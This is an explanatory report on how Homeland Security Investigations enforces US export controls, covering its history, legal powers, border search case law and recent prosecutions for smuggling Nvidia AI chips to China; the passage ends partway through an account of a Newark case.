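# Homeland Security Investigations and the enforcement of US export controls

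## How a customs service came to investigate illegal exports

Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) is the criminal investigative arm of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It is a division of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which most Americans know for arresting and deporting immigrants. HSI has over 10,400 employees, including more than 7,100 special agents, and works across the United States and in 53 countries, according to Roll Call's *Homeland Security investigative unit in spotlight in Omar probe* (2026). It investigates crimes including drug smuggling, child exploitation, money laundering and illegal arms dealing.

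HSI's Counter-Proliferation Investigations (CPI) program investigates illegal exports. Its task, according to ICE's *Counter-Proliferation Investigations* page, is to keep hostile governments, terrorist networks and criminal organizations from acquiring American military equipment, technical data, sensitive technology and components for weapons of mass destruction. CPI agents also investigate violations of US sanctions, which bar or limit dealings with particular countries, companies and people. In recent years, the technology has come to include chips for training and running AI models.

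An export control is a legal restriction on sending particular goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. An exporter of a controlled item may need an export license, which is government permission to send a given item to a given destination or user, or for a given use. Controls can cover military goods such as missile parts, and also dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. In 1993 GAO, the audit office of Congress, gave certain electronic equipment and various chemicals as examples. In the 1980s the restricted goods included some models of IBM personal computer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Untouchables*.

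Several agencies help enforce these rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules for dual-use exports and issues the licenses. Its Office of Export Enforcement (OEE) investigates violations. The State Department licenses exports of military items. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), a sister agency of ICE, inspects people and cargo at the ports. The FBI also investigates export crimes, and its work often overlaps with HSI's. HSI agents build criminal cases, which federal prosecutors take to court. HSI does not write export rules or issue licenses.

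### Operation Exodus

HSI inherited this work from the US Customs Service. In *Oversight of Homeland Security Investigations*, Berger (2024), then head of HSI, dated its authority and expertise in the field to the founding of Customs in 1789. But the program in anything like its present form began in 1981, when Customs launched Operation Exodus, a campaign against efforts by the Soviet Union and its allies to buy Western technology for their armed forces. Inspectors began examining far more outbound merchandise, and agents went after the people behind the illegal shipments. One early target allegedly shipped multispectral scanners, a kind of imaging equipment, to the Soviet Union. The Commerce Department expanded its own enforcement the same year, so two departments were pursuing smugglers of dual-use goods from the start. Congress divided the powers between them in 1985.

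Customs had a large advantage because it already had inspectors where people and goods left the country. By 2002 it had more than 7,200 inspectors at 301 ports, and they needed no warrant to search people, vehicles and cargo leaving the country. In *Customs Official Outlines Export Control Law Enforcement*, the Customs official Mercier (2002) told a commission on China that every other federal agency with export restrictions relied on Customs to enforce them at the border.

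Mercier also told the commission that inspectors and agents working under Operation Exodus had seized over $1.2 billion in merchandise since 1981. Since fiscal year 1998, Customs had opened 558 criminal investigations into unlawful exports of technology to China, and 64 had led to an arrest, an indictment or a seizure. The China investigations had produced 32 arrests, 24 indictments, 21 convictions and seizures worth about $3.8 million.

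The $1.2 billion total is probably less informative than the China figures. It covers two decades of seized goods of every kind, including munitions and shipments to embargoed countries, and doesn't show how much got through. The China figures are a better guide to how hard these investigations are. Only about one in nine had led to any enforcement action by January 2002, although some of the newer ones were presumably still open. The low value of the seizures may understate their importance, since a small, inexpensive component can matter a great deal to a weapons program.

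In one of Mercier's examples, the Defense Security Service, a Pentagon agency, told Customs agents in Baltimore in May 2001 that a man in Missouri was trying to obtain encryption technology for illegal export to China. The agents opened an undercover investigation and contacted him with the manufacturer's help. That August they arrested him and an alleged partner in Los Angeles for attempting to send the devices to China through Singapore. A third suspect, who lived in Singapore, remained a fugitive. Sending goods through a third country, known as transshipment, puts part of the scheme, and often some of the suspects, beyond easy reach of American agents.

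### From Customs to ICE

The attacks of September 11, 2001 led to the largest change in the program's history, though export controls had little to do with it. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 created DHS and merged the investigators of the Customs Service with those of the Immigration and Naturalization Service. From 2003 both groups worked in the new ICE, while the port inspectors went to CBP, another DHS agency. This separated the inspectors who opened crates from the investigators who built criminal cases, who had worked for a single service under Operation Exodus. *From Mardi Gras to the Philippines* (2021), a review of HSI by the think tank CNAS, explains that the investigators kept their customs powers, including the power to search at the border.

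ICE's investigators first worked in an Office of Investigations, which already had a counter-proliferation unit. In June 2010 ICE combined its criminal investigation offices into a directorate called Homeland Security Investigations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Investigations, a Directorate within U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2015). Official accounts of HSI's age differ as a result. Berger told Congress that the 2002 act had established HSI, which is true of the merged workforce, but the organization has had its current name only since 2010.

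The former customs and immigration agents did not settle easily into one agency. ICE's other main division, Enforcement and Removal Operations, detains and deports people, and many HSI agents came to see the association as a burden. In June 2018, 19 of HSI's special agents in charge, who run its regional offices, asked the secretary of homeland security to make HSI a separate agency within DHS. They wrote that police and officials in many places refused to work with HSI because they linked it to deportations. They also objected that the department had moved HSI funds to other parts of ICE three times since 2011 to pay for civil immigration enforcement, including $34.5 million in 2016, according to the Texas Observer's *ICE Criminal Investigators Ask to Be Distanced from Detentions, Deportations*.

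ICE's leadership refused. Its acting deputy director, who also ran the deportation division, said that the two divisions had "very complementary missions" (Lucas, 2018, *No. 2 ICE Official Rejects Subordinates’ Push to Split Agency*). Senior HSI agents tried again in December 2021 with an internal report that listed 77 instances in which the tie to ICE had damaged relations with local police, universities and community groups. This damage mattered for export enforcement because the program depends on companies and campuses to report suspicious buyers.

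In April 2024, HSI received its own website, free of ICE insignia, and new email addresses for its employees. ICE's acting director, who had signed the 2018 letter, compared the arrangement to the Marines' place in the Department of the Navy. Miroff (2024) reports in *Homeland Security investigative agency seeks rebrand, without ICE* that full independence would have taken an act of Congress, and that officials conceded a later administration could undo the rebranding. ICE's announcement of the website, *Homeland Security Investigations Launches* (2024), is now marked as archived and not reflecting current practice.

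HSI is still part of ICE. Rahman and Gooding described it as ICE's criminal investigative arm in *ICE Eyes Major Nationwide Expansion With Up to 1,500 Analysts* in December 2026. That year, because of this connection, funding for export investigations depended on the outcome of a dispute over immigration raids. Congress deadlocked over the raids in February, and when it agreed in April to fund most of DHS, it left out ICE and therefore HSI. President Trump signed a separate law on June 10 that provided $7.45 billion to fund HSI for three years, Roll Call reported.

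### How the program works now

According to the HSI official Mancuso (2024), in *Improving Export Controls Enforcement*, CPI has three units: the Counter-Proliferation Investigations Unit, the Counterproliferation Mission Center in Huntsville, Alabama, and the Export Enforcement Coordination Center (E2C2). Agents in HSI's field offices handle most of the cases, and the three units exist mainly to help them.

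The investigations unit is the program's headquarters office. According to ICE's *Counter-Proliferation Investigations Unit*, a fact sheet from before the 2010 renaming, the unit developed Project Shield America, an outreach scheme in which agents visit companies that make or export sensitive goods. The idea goes back to Project Gemini, which Customs started in 1983. Customs launched Project Shield America in December 2001, less than three months after the September 11 attacks, and invited OEE and the FBI to take part.

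On a visit, the agents explain the export laws, when a company needs a license, and which agency licenses which product. They also describe the "red flags" that suggest an illegal buyer and ask the company to call if it receives a suspicious inquiry. A manufacturer's sales staff may hear from a smuggler well before any agent does, and a manufacturer willing to help can make an undercover operation possible, as in the encryption case of 2001. ICE has also promoted the visits as a way to keep competition fair, arguing that a company with a careful compliance program should not lose business to a less careful competitor. The visits work best with companies that want to obey the law, because a company that is knowingly involved in illegal exports has no reason to call.

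The Huntsville center used to be called Exodus Command South, a name left over from 1981. Its specialists and contractors train field agents, develop leads for them and help with their cases. Agents need this help because export cases are unusually technical. An agent may have to work out what a component does, whether it needs a license for a certain country, and whether the buyer on the paperwork is the real one. Mancuso told the Senate that after Russia invaded Ukraine, HSI used equipment recovered from the battlefield to identify American parts in Russian weapons, then used those parts to develop leads on the brokers and front companies that had supplied them.

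### The Export Enforcement Coordination Center

Unlike the other two, the third unit draws most of its members from outside HSI. It addresses a problem caused by the agencies' overlapping powers. *Export Control Enforcement*, an Obama-era government summary, lists both ICE and the FBI as investigating violations of the arms export law, the dual-use regulations and the sanctions laws, and Commerce as investigating many of the same dual-use and sanctions violations. Agents from two agencies could therefore work on the same company without knowing it. One might be posing as a supplier while another was preparing to question the buyer, or Commerce might send a company an administrative penalty notice and alert a suspect in a criminal case.

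ICE had tried to coordinate export enforcement through a voluntary network, the National Export Enforcement Coordination Network. On November 9, 2010, President Obama signed Executive Order 13558, which required the secretary of homeland security to set up a center where agencies would coordinate their export cases. The Export Enforcement Coordination Center (E2C2) opened on March 7, 2012.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Export Enforcement Coordination Center* (2010), requires the director to be a senior DHS official, and DHS fills the post from HSI. The two deputy directors come from Commerce and Justice, in practice from OEE and the FBI. The center also has a liaison from the intelligence community. According to ICE, 24 agencies now have representatives at the center, drawn from the Departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, State, Energy, Treasury and Defense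 and from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. According to ICE's *New federal interagency enforcement center opens*, the participants at the opening included BIS, CBP, the Defense Criminal Investigative Service and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile.

The center's basic job is deconfliction, which means checking whether another agency already has a criminal or administrative case on the same target. If two agencies overlap, they can work together or continue separately, each aware of the other. If their field offices cannot agree, the dispute goes up to the center. E2C2 also passes information between investigators and the intelligence agencies, and it gives investigators a single point of contact with the offices that issue licenses. This contact is useful because whether a shipment was a crime often depends on whether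 it needed a license and whether anyone had applied for one.

The executive order that created the Export Enforcement Coordination Center tells agencies to share information "to the maximum extent possible," but only encourages them to lend staff, at their own expense. It gives no agency exclusive or primary authority to investigate. HSI supplies the center's director, but that does not entitle it to take a case from the FBI or OEE. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Executive Order Creates Export Enforcement Coordination Center* (2010), told clients that FBI, Treasury and ICE agents would no longer approach a company separately over the same incident, but the center can prevent such accidental overlap only if the agencies tell it what they are doing.

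It also hosts joint groups that work on particular problems. By 2024 one group, with members from BIS, CBP, the Energy Department and the Huntsville center, was searching trade data for signs that American goods were reaching Russia through other countries. Another was looking for purchasing networks that served Hamas and Hezbollah.

### What counts as a counter-proliferation case

The counter-proliferation program's caseload is broader, and often more ordinary, than the nuclear parts and missile guidance its name suggests. Five of the twelve notable cases ICE lists are about guns. In the first, a trafficker got 19.5 years in prison for supplying weapons, including .50 caliber rifles and grenade launchers, to part of the Sinaloa Cartel in Mexico. In another, a ring allegedly hid firearms in boxing equipment and speakers bound for Trinidad and Tobago.

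Other cases involve the export of information. A woman in Florida ran a company that won contracts to supply parts for American aircraft carriers, submarines and tanks. She and her partners illegally sent export-controlled drawings to Turkey, had the parts made there, and removed the signs of their origin before delivery. She received a 15-month sentence. In a separate case, prosecutors charged a Chinese national with conspiring to send China 70 drawings that covered aviation, submarine, radar and missile technology, among other things.

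Sanctions cases can look even less like ordinary smuggling. In February 2024, prosecutors charged two foreign nationals with plotting to sell Iranian oil to China for the benefit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The men allegedly faked ships' tracking signals and moved the oil from tanker to tanker to hide where it came from. By April, HSI and its partners had seized 4.8 million barrels, worth an estimated $289 million, from eight tankers, according to Mancuso.

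The case on the list most like the old Exodus cases is perhaps that of two Russians charged in September 2024 over laser welding machines for a plant in Yekaterinburg. The indictment alleges that they knew the machines were for the part of the plant that worked on nuclear weapons. No case on the list involves AI chips, though the latest dated entry is from January 2025.

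## What HSI may enforce, search and seize

According to ICE, HSI has authority to investigate violations of "all U.S. export control laws and regulations." That is broadly right. HSI has jurisdiction over export crimes, so its agents can investigate them and take cases to prosecutors. It can also search people and goods and seize what it finds. But it depends on BIS or the State Department to decide whether an export needed a license.

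### The export crimes

Prosecutors choose among several statutes, depending on what left the country and where it was going. The Arms Export Control Act (AECA), 22 U.S.C. 2778, covers military items. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) covers dual-use items through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS writes. Most sanctions cases rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), and a few on the older Trading with the Enemy Act. A general smuggling statute, 18 U.S.C. 554, covers goods of any kind.

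| Law | What it forbids | Mental state | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECA | Exporting items on the US Munitions List without a license; false statements in license applications | Willful | 20 years and $1 million per violation |
| ECRA | Violating the dual-use rules or a license, or helping someone else to | Willful | 20 years and $1 million |
| IEEPA | Violating sanctions orders, regulations or licenses | Willful | 20 years and $1 million |
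| Trading with the Enemy Act | Violating the act, or rules and licenses under it | Willful | 20 years and $1 million |
| 18 U.S.C. 554 | Sending goods abroad contrary to any US law or regulation | Fraudulent or knowing | 10 years and a fine |

ECRA applies to many people besides the exporter. The U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* makes it unlawful to buy, store, finance or forward an item while knowing that someone has broken the export rules with it or is about to. It also prohibits lying to an official of any federal agency, including DHS, during an export investigation.

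Willfulness is usually the hardest part to prove. Courts generally take "willfully" to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, so a company that honestly misreads a technical rule has not committed a crime. Agents therefore look for evidence of knowledge, such as false paperwork, earlier warnings or messages about avoiding customs. Much of that evidence is on phones and laptops, so searches of those devices are very important in export cases.

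The smuggling statute carries half the prison term but is more flexible. The U.S. Code's *§ 554. Smuggling goods from the United States* also covers people who buy, hide or help move goods before export, if they know the export will be illegal. It is a common charge. TRAC's *Smuggling goods from the United States*, a compilation of federal court data, shows 180 prosecutions and 140 convictions across all agencies in the first half of fiscal year 2026. Those totals cover every kind of merchandise, so they don't show how many cases involved sensitive technology.

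Sanctions cases also allow more time, which helps investigators because they often learn of a shipment years afterward. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1705. Penalties*, prosecutors have ten years to bring an IEEPA indictment, instead of the usual federal limit of five. Congress set the longer limit in April 2024.

HSI has no power to impose civil penalties under these export laws. For dual-use violations, that power belongs to the Commerce Department, which can fine a violator $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and can ban the violator from exporting. Commerce doesn't have to prove willfulness. The State Department has a similar power over arms exports. If HSI agents find a violation but can't show that anyone intended to break the law, their most useful step may be to give the file to one of those departments.

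### From divided territory to overlapping powers

ICE's claim is hardest to test for dual-use items, because the law that once gave customs agents an explicit role is no longer in force. The 1985 amendments to the Export Administration Act divided enforcement largely by place. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4614. Enforcement*, the Customs Service could search, detain and seize goods at the ports, and it was responsible for most investigations abroad. Commerce had the same search and seizure powers in the rest of the country but needed Customs' agreement to use them at a port. Commerce's investigative power abroad was mostly limited to checking on buyers before it issued a license and on goods after they had shipped.

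ECRA repealed most of the old act in 2018 and did not repeat this division. Its enforcement section, which PolicyRisk reproduces in *§4820 Enforcement*, does not assign the ports to Customs or its successors. The section lets the secretary of commerce investigate inside and outside the United States, and the secretary's officers may search and seize controlled items, carry firearms, make arrests and run undercover companies. Commerce has these powers "in addition to relevant enforcement authorities of other Federal agencies."

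BIS then rewrote its regulations to match. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Authority of the Office of Export Enforcement* (2014) had authorized and directed Customs officials, BIS officials and postmasters to enforce the dual-use rules. BIS's *Revisions to Export Enforcement Provisions* (2020) removed Customs and the postmasters on the ground that ECRA did not mention their authority. The regulation, 15 CFR 758.7, now covers only OEE officials and any other federal officials whom OEE designates.

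That change did not end HSI's role in dual-use cases. BIS stated in the same rule that the change did not affect other agencies' powers under other laws. Under a rule of construction in ECRA, nothing in the statute limits "the enforcement authorities of the Department of Homeland Security." ECRA therefore preserves HSI's powers but is not their source.

HSI uses customs powers that it inherited from the Customs Service. One of the oldest, 19 U.S.C. 1581, lets a customs officer stop and search a vessel or vehicle and any person, package or cargo on board. Another, 19 U.S.C. 1589a, lets customs officers carry firearms, serve warrants and make arrests for federal felonies. The smuggling statute connects these powers to export controls because it forbids exports contrary to any law or regulation. Someone who knowingly ships a dual-use item without a required license can therefore be guilty of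 smuggling as well as of violating ECRA. ICE's *Customs Cross Designation* describes how the agency authorizes other federal, state, local and sometimes foreign officers to enforce customs laws.

HSI's authority is more explicit for military goods. A State Department regulation, which FindLaw reproduces as *Authority of U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, authorizes ICE and CBP officers by name to investigate, detain or seize illegal exports of defense articles and technical data.

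Some of the most useful enforcement powers belong to Commerce. Its OEE can demand business records from exporters and foreign buyers under ECRA, and it can order a carrier to unload a shipment or bring it back after it has left the country. Although HSI has jurisdiction, an HSI agent can't use those powers in a dual-use case unless OEE designates the agent to do so.

### Who decides whether an export needed a license

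Most of the items in HSI's dual-use cases can be exported legally to at least some places. A machine may need a license for Russia but not for Canada, or only if the buyer works on missiles. To convict someone of exporting without a license, prosecutors have to prove that the rules required a license for that item, destination, user or use, and that the exporter didn't have one. HSI agents can collect the facts, but they turn to BIS for an official determination on a dual-use item and to the State Department for one on a military item.

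Sometimes it is fairly obvious that an item is controlled. When CBP officers at Dulles airport found handgun barrels in a traveler's luggage in 2016, they knew from their training that the barrels were on the Munitions List. A search of government records then showed that he had neither a license nor a pending application. In another case, an HSI agent at Los Angeles airport found small plastic o-rings in a suitcase. He knew that Iran's air force had been looking for o-rings for its aircraft, so he kept them. After speaking with the manufacturer, he concluded that they were probably not controlled and mailed them back.

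License applications and determinations are confidential, but ECRA requires officials who hold information relevant to enforcement to share it with the other enforcement agencies, as long as they can protect intelligence and police sources. But if licensing officials decide that an item needed no license, the charge of exporting it without one fails, however suspicious the shipment looked. A false statement on the export paperwork might still be a crime.

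### Searching and seizing goods on their way out

The Fourth Amendment normally requires officers to have a warrant, based on probable cause, before they search someone's property. Under an exception for the border, officers at a land crossing, seaport or international airport may open luggage and cargo without a warrant or any suspicion. The exception covers departures as well as arrivals because, as the Fourth Circuit explained in *United States v. Kolsuz* (2018), a government's sovereign power to control what crosses its border includes exports. The same court had reached that conclusion in 1995, and the Sixth Circuit applied it to an outbound shipping container in 2003.

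The 1985 law was stricter, requiring a customs officer enforcing it to have "reasonable cause to suspect" an illegal export before opening a package. This requirement ended when the law lapsed.

CBP officers usually open the containers and suitcases. They see the export filings and can pull a shipment or a bag aside, and HSI agents often tell them which one to pull. An agent may have a tip from a manufacturer or a government computer alert that a suspect has booked a flight. HSI agents can also search at the border themselves, and they normally take over once there is a possible crime to investigate. They interview suspects, examine devices, trace the buyer and make arrests.

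If the officers can't tell whether an item needs a license, they may detain it while they find out. The old act limited this to 20 days for certain goods that exporters could ship under a general license. Even without a fixed limit, the Constitution requires that a detention stay reasonable in scope and length. Seizure is more serious because the government means to keep the goods. To seize them, officers generally need probable cause to believe that the export is illegal. Under 22 U.S.C. 401, they can also seize the vessel, vehicle or aircraft carrying the goods.

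The government becomes the owner through forfeiture, in one of three ways. In an administrative forfeiture, the agency notifies the people with an interest in the property and keeps it if nobody files a claim. Customs law generally limits this route to goods worth $500,000 or less. If someone files a claim, or the property is worth more than the limit, prosecutors can bring a civil case against the property itself. They don't need to convict anyone, which is useful when the smuggler is abroad. A court can also order forfeiture as part of a criminal sentence. Under ECRA, this covers the exported item, property used in the crime and the gross proceeds.

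Away from the border, HSI agents and BIS officers can generally search a warehouse or an office only with a warrant, with the owner's consent or in an emergency. BIS's regulation lists factories and freight forwarders' premises among the places its officers may search, but it also requires them to follow the Fourth Amendment. The best time to search without a warrant is therefore when the goods are about to leave the country.

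### Laptops and phones

The rules for crates are fairly settled. The rules for electronic devices are not, and two export cases show why.

The defendant in *United States v. Kim* (2015), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, was Jae Shik Kim, a Korean businessman. HSI had arrested a Chinese buyer named Yang, who said in October 2012 that Kim had sold him six accelerometers about four years earlier. Accelerometers are sensors used in aircraft and missile navigation, and Yang had passed these six on to customers from Iran. The HSI agent on the case decided to search Kim's computer the next time Kim visited the United States.

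That December, the agent stopped Kim on the jetway in Los Angeles as he was leaving, took his laptop and let him board. The agent had already searched Kim's checked luggage and found no accelerometers, only the o-rings and a few other industrial items. A specialist in San Diego copied the whole hard drive and searched it for 22 keywords, including "missile," "Honeywell" and "export." About 5,900 files matched. The agent spent several days reading and found emails about the old sale. He applied for a warrant only after this search, and did no further searching once he had it.

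Judge Amy Berman Jackson suppressed the emails, so prosecutors couldn't use them at trial. The government had argued that a laptop is a container and that agents may search containers at the border without limit. Jackson replied that on this reasoning the border search doctrine "has no borders." The examination had taken place about 150 miles from the airport, after Kim had left, with no limit on its length or scope. She called the question of suspicion "a close case," but found that the agent was looking for evidence of a past crime, had little reason to think Kim was committing a new one, and had not watched him during the visit. The ABA Journal reported in *Laptop seized at border isn't like a handbag, judge says* that she also stressed how much a laptop can hold, including deleted files.

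Prosecutors then dropped the case. A lawyer quoted in Foster Global's *Laptop Evidence Suppressed, Feds Drop Criminal Case Against Businessman* thought they did not want to defend such a search before an appeals court. The same trial court had reached the opposite result a few months earlier in *United States v. Hassanshahi* (2014), another Iran case involving a laptop taken at Los Angeles airport, because the judge in that case found reasonable suspicion.

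Hamza Kolsuz, the traveler with the handgun barrels, was a much easier target. Officers in New York had found gun parts in his luggage in 2012 and again in 2013, and had explained the license rules to him the first time. In February 2016, CBP officers at Dulles searched his bags before a flight to Turkey and found 18 handgun barrels, 26 magazines and a conversion kit. They looked through his iPhone by hand and arrested him. An agent then took the phone to an HSI office about four miles away, where a forensic examination lasted a month and produced an 896-page report. The judge relied partly on messages from the phone to find that Kolsuz had acted willfully, and sentenced him to 30 months in prison.

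The Fourth Circuit upheld the conviction. It held that the examination was still a border search even though Kolsuz was in custody, the phone was miles from the airport and the work took a month. Officers had found him trying to smuggle gun parts, and they had good reason to think the phone would reveal other shipments already under way. But the court held that a forensic search of a phone is so intrusive that officers need some individual suspicion. It declined to decide whether they need more than reasonable suspicion, such as probable cause and a warrant. The officers had relied in good faith on earlier decisions that required no warrant, so the evidence was admissible even if a warrant was required.

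The main difference between the cases is probably the evidence of continuing crime, since both searches were very thorough and took place away from the airport. This is a problem for HSI, because many export investigations begin as Kim's did, with a witness describing an old shipment. In such cases, applying for a warrant before searching is safer.

Other courts have ruled differently. Two weeks after *Kolsuz*, the Eleventh Circuit ruled that forensic searches at the border need no suspicion at all. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held in *United States v. Cano* that officers without a warrant may search a phone for contraband stored on it, but not for evidence of border crimes. Controlled technical drawings might count as contraband under that rule, while emails arranging a sale probably would not. The First Circuit rejected that limit in 2021. In 2024 a federal trial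 judge in Brooklyn went further than any of these appeals courts and required a warrant even for a manual search of a phone. As a result, an HSI agent's power to search a phone depended partly on which airport the suspect used.

CBP's policy since 2018 has been somewhat stricter than the Eleventh Circuit's rule. Officers may look through a device by hand without suspicion, but they need reasonable suspicion of a customs violation or a national security concern to connect equipment that copies or analyzes the device's contents.

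Civil liberties groups want a warrant requirement and rely mainly on *Riley v. California* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that filed a brief supporting Kolsuz, has pointed out that *Riley* concerned searches by hand, which reveal less than forensic searches. Kolsuz's lawyers added that the government already had Kolsuz, his phone and the gun parts, so there was nothing left to stop at the border. HSI raises a particular concern because it can use its customs powers in many kinds of case. *A Realignment for Homeland Security Investigations* (Levinson-Waldman, 2023) argued that the agency spends time on routine immigration enforcement and that Congress should rein in its surveillance.

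In *Kolsuz*, the government replied that the search was partly meant to stop other illegal shipments, which is what border searches are for. This is a better argument than the one about containers in *Kim*, but it works only when agents have a reason to suspect that more shipments are coming. It also doesn't explain why agents who already hold the phone can't take the time to seek a warrant. Judge Wilkinson, who agreed with the result in *Kolsuz* but not all of the reasoning, thought Congress should set the standard, since legislators are better placed than judges to weigh privacy against the risks at the border.

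## How HSI's powers apply to AI chips

Before HSI took on AI chip cases, it tried to trace the more ordinary semiconductors in Russian and Iranian weapons back to their buyers. In August 2022 Russian forces were using Iranian-made Shahed drones in Ukraine, and some of the drones' microchips and GPS parts came from the United States. According to Mancuso, HSI opened 85 percent more export and sanctions cases involving Russia in fiscal year 2023 than in 2022, and 60 percent more involving Iran. He gave no totals, and many of those investigations may have ended without results.

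HSI and BIS investigated Eleview, a Virginia company that illegally exported goods, including dual-use items, through Kazakhstan. Two men, Nayandin and Borisenko, received prison sentences of three years and one year, according to the Justice Department. The department also announced that HSI had joined the FBI and BIS in investigating an alleged scheme to export a machine for making semiconductors.

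Investigations involving AI chips have to start with purchase orders, payments and shipments, because American agents are unlikely ever to recover a chip from a Chinese data center. By contrast, a drone part found in Ukraine may have markings that investigators can trace to its seller.

### Which chips need a license for China

Most AI models run on graphics processing units, or GPUs, and the prosecutions described here involve GPUs designed by the American company Nvidia. On October 7, 2022, BIS began requiring licenses to send the most powerful GPUs to China, including Hong Kong. A year later it extended the rules to chips that Nvidia had developed for the Chinese market after the first restrictions.

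*Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), written by a Commerce Department agent for a Houston court, summarizes the thresholds. They depend on a chip's "total processing performance," which is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The controls apply to data center chips that score 4,800 or more, and to those that score 1,600 or more if their performance per unit of area is also high enough. Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200, the chips in most of the prosecutions, all require a license for export to China.

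In December 2025 President Trump signaled that he would let Nvidia sell H200s to "approved customers" in China, as Newsio (2025) reported. By June 2026 his policy permitted sales to vetted Chinese customers, though exporters still needed permission. An officer inspecting H200s bound for China therefore could not tell from the chips alone whether the shipment was legal, because that depended on the license and the identity of the buyer.

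BIS tightened the rules for other countries in November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. This probably helps HSI more than the H200 policy hinders it. Under the earlier rules, a smuggler could often send chips to Malaysia without a license, and the crime was planning to send them on to China. Now most unlicensed shipments to Malaysia are illegal when they leave, and officers can check for the license at the port.

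### The Tampa case

On November 19, 2025, federal agents arrested four people. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that they sent Nvidia chips to China. HSI investigated the case with BIS and the Defense Criminal Investigative Service (DCIS), which belongs to the Pentagon's inspector general.

Prosecutors say Hon Ning Ho of Tampa and Cham Li of California bought the chips through a company they controlled, Janford Realtor. Brian Raymond, who ran an electronics company in Alabama, allegedly supplied chips to Ho. The fourth defendant, Jing Chen, was in Tampa on a student visa. The group allegedly exported 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing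 H100s and one of 50 H200s. The Justice Department did not say which agency stopped them.

To convict the four of violating ECRA, prosecutors have to use these facts to prove the elements of the crime. They should easily be able to show that the law controlled the goods, since BIS classifies each chip. They can use BIS's records to show that none of the four ever sought a license.

The destination is harder to prove. Shipping records that end in Malaysia or Thailand would not prove an illegal export under the rules at the time, so prosecutors need evidence that the chips were going on to China. For the two blocked exports, they don't have to show that anything arrived, because ECRA also covers attempts and conspiracies.

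The remaining element is willfulness. Prosecutors allege that the four knew they needed licenses and lied about where the chips were going, using false paperwork and fake contracts. Janford's name may also help the government. The company was supposedly in real estate but never took part in a real estate transaction, so a jury might question why it was buying supercomputers.

The same evidence supports the smuggling charges. For the money laundering charges, prosecutors point to more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China that allegedly paid for the scheme. Sending money into the United States to promote smuggling can be money laundering even if the sender earned it lawfully.

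All four defendants are charged with conspiring to violate ECRA and to launder money. Ho also faces four ECRA counts, three smuggling counts and nine money laundering counts. Raymond faces two additional ECRA counts, one smuggling count and seven money laundering counts, while Li and Chen each face one additional ECRA count and one smuggling count. Raymond was allegedly a supplier inside the United States, so the case against him depends heavily on what he knew about the chips' destination.

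### Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities in a Houston investigation called Operation Gatekeeper, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. He and the company received more than $50 million from China to help pay for the chips. The government separately seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

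HSI's Dallas office investigated the case with BIS's Dallas office and FBI agents from New York and Washington. Two other men were arrested that winter, and the announcement reports no conviction for either. Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, was charged with conspiring to violate ECRA. Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, was charged with conspiring to smuggle goods.

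The complaint against Yuan gives the best account of how the agencies worked. In May 2025, agents learned that pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse were bound for China. Two days later, an undercover agent and others visited and saw workers putting a fake company's labels on the chips. BIS detained the goods. A suspected conspirator then offered $1 million for the chips' release. Yuan allegedly helped arrange for people to inspect the chips before payment and discussed a false story to tell BIS about the customer.

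The conspirators' export filings described the chips as "adapters" and similar parts. Customs inspections are good at catching this kind of lie because an officer can open the box and compare the contents with the paperwork. But in New Jersey, the agents acted on a tip and reached the goods before they got to a port. Fox credits HSI as a joint investigator, but BIS detained the chips and Commerce agents swore both complaints, including the one against Gong (O'Neill, 2025, *Criminal Complaint*).

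The new H200 policy complicated a Houston chip smuggling prosecution, probably one of the Gatekeeper cases. In early June 2026 a judge ordered prosecutors to give the defense internal White House communications about the relaxed restrictions, and had indicated he would dismiss the case if they refused, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). He withdrew the order on June 15 and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

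The Tampa case raises the same question. FOX 13's *Weeks after Tampa indictments over AI chip smuggling, Trump authorizes exports* describes a reporter asking the US attorney there what the change meant for the defendants. The legal effect is probably small, because a later policy doesn't license an earlier shipment. But the change may make a jury less willing to believe that the chips were dangerous.

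### A phone at Newark airport

HSI's customs powers are clearest in a case where no chips left the country. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong and the Americans Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to smuggle chips to China through Thailand. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* lists BIS, DCIS, HSI and the FBI as investigators.

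In October 2023, English allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California manufacturer, in the name of a Thai company. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a license to be exported to China. He certified that none of the servers were going there. The manufacturer became suspicious when he asked it to copy Zheng, whose company was in China, on an email about compliance. The chip designer couldn't verify the Thai customer, and the sale collapsed. A second attempt in April 2024 also failed.

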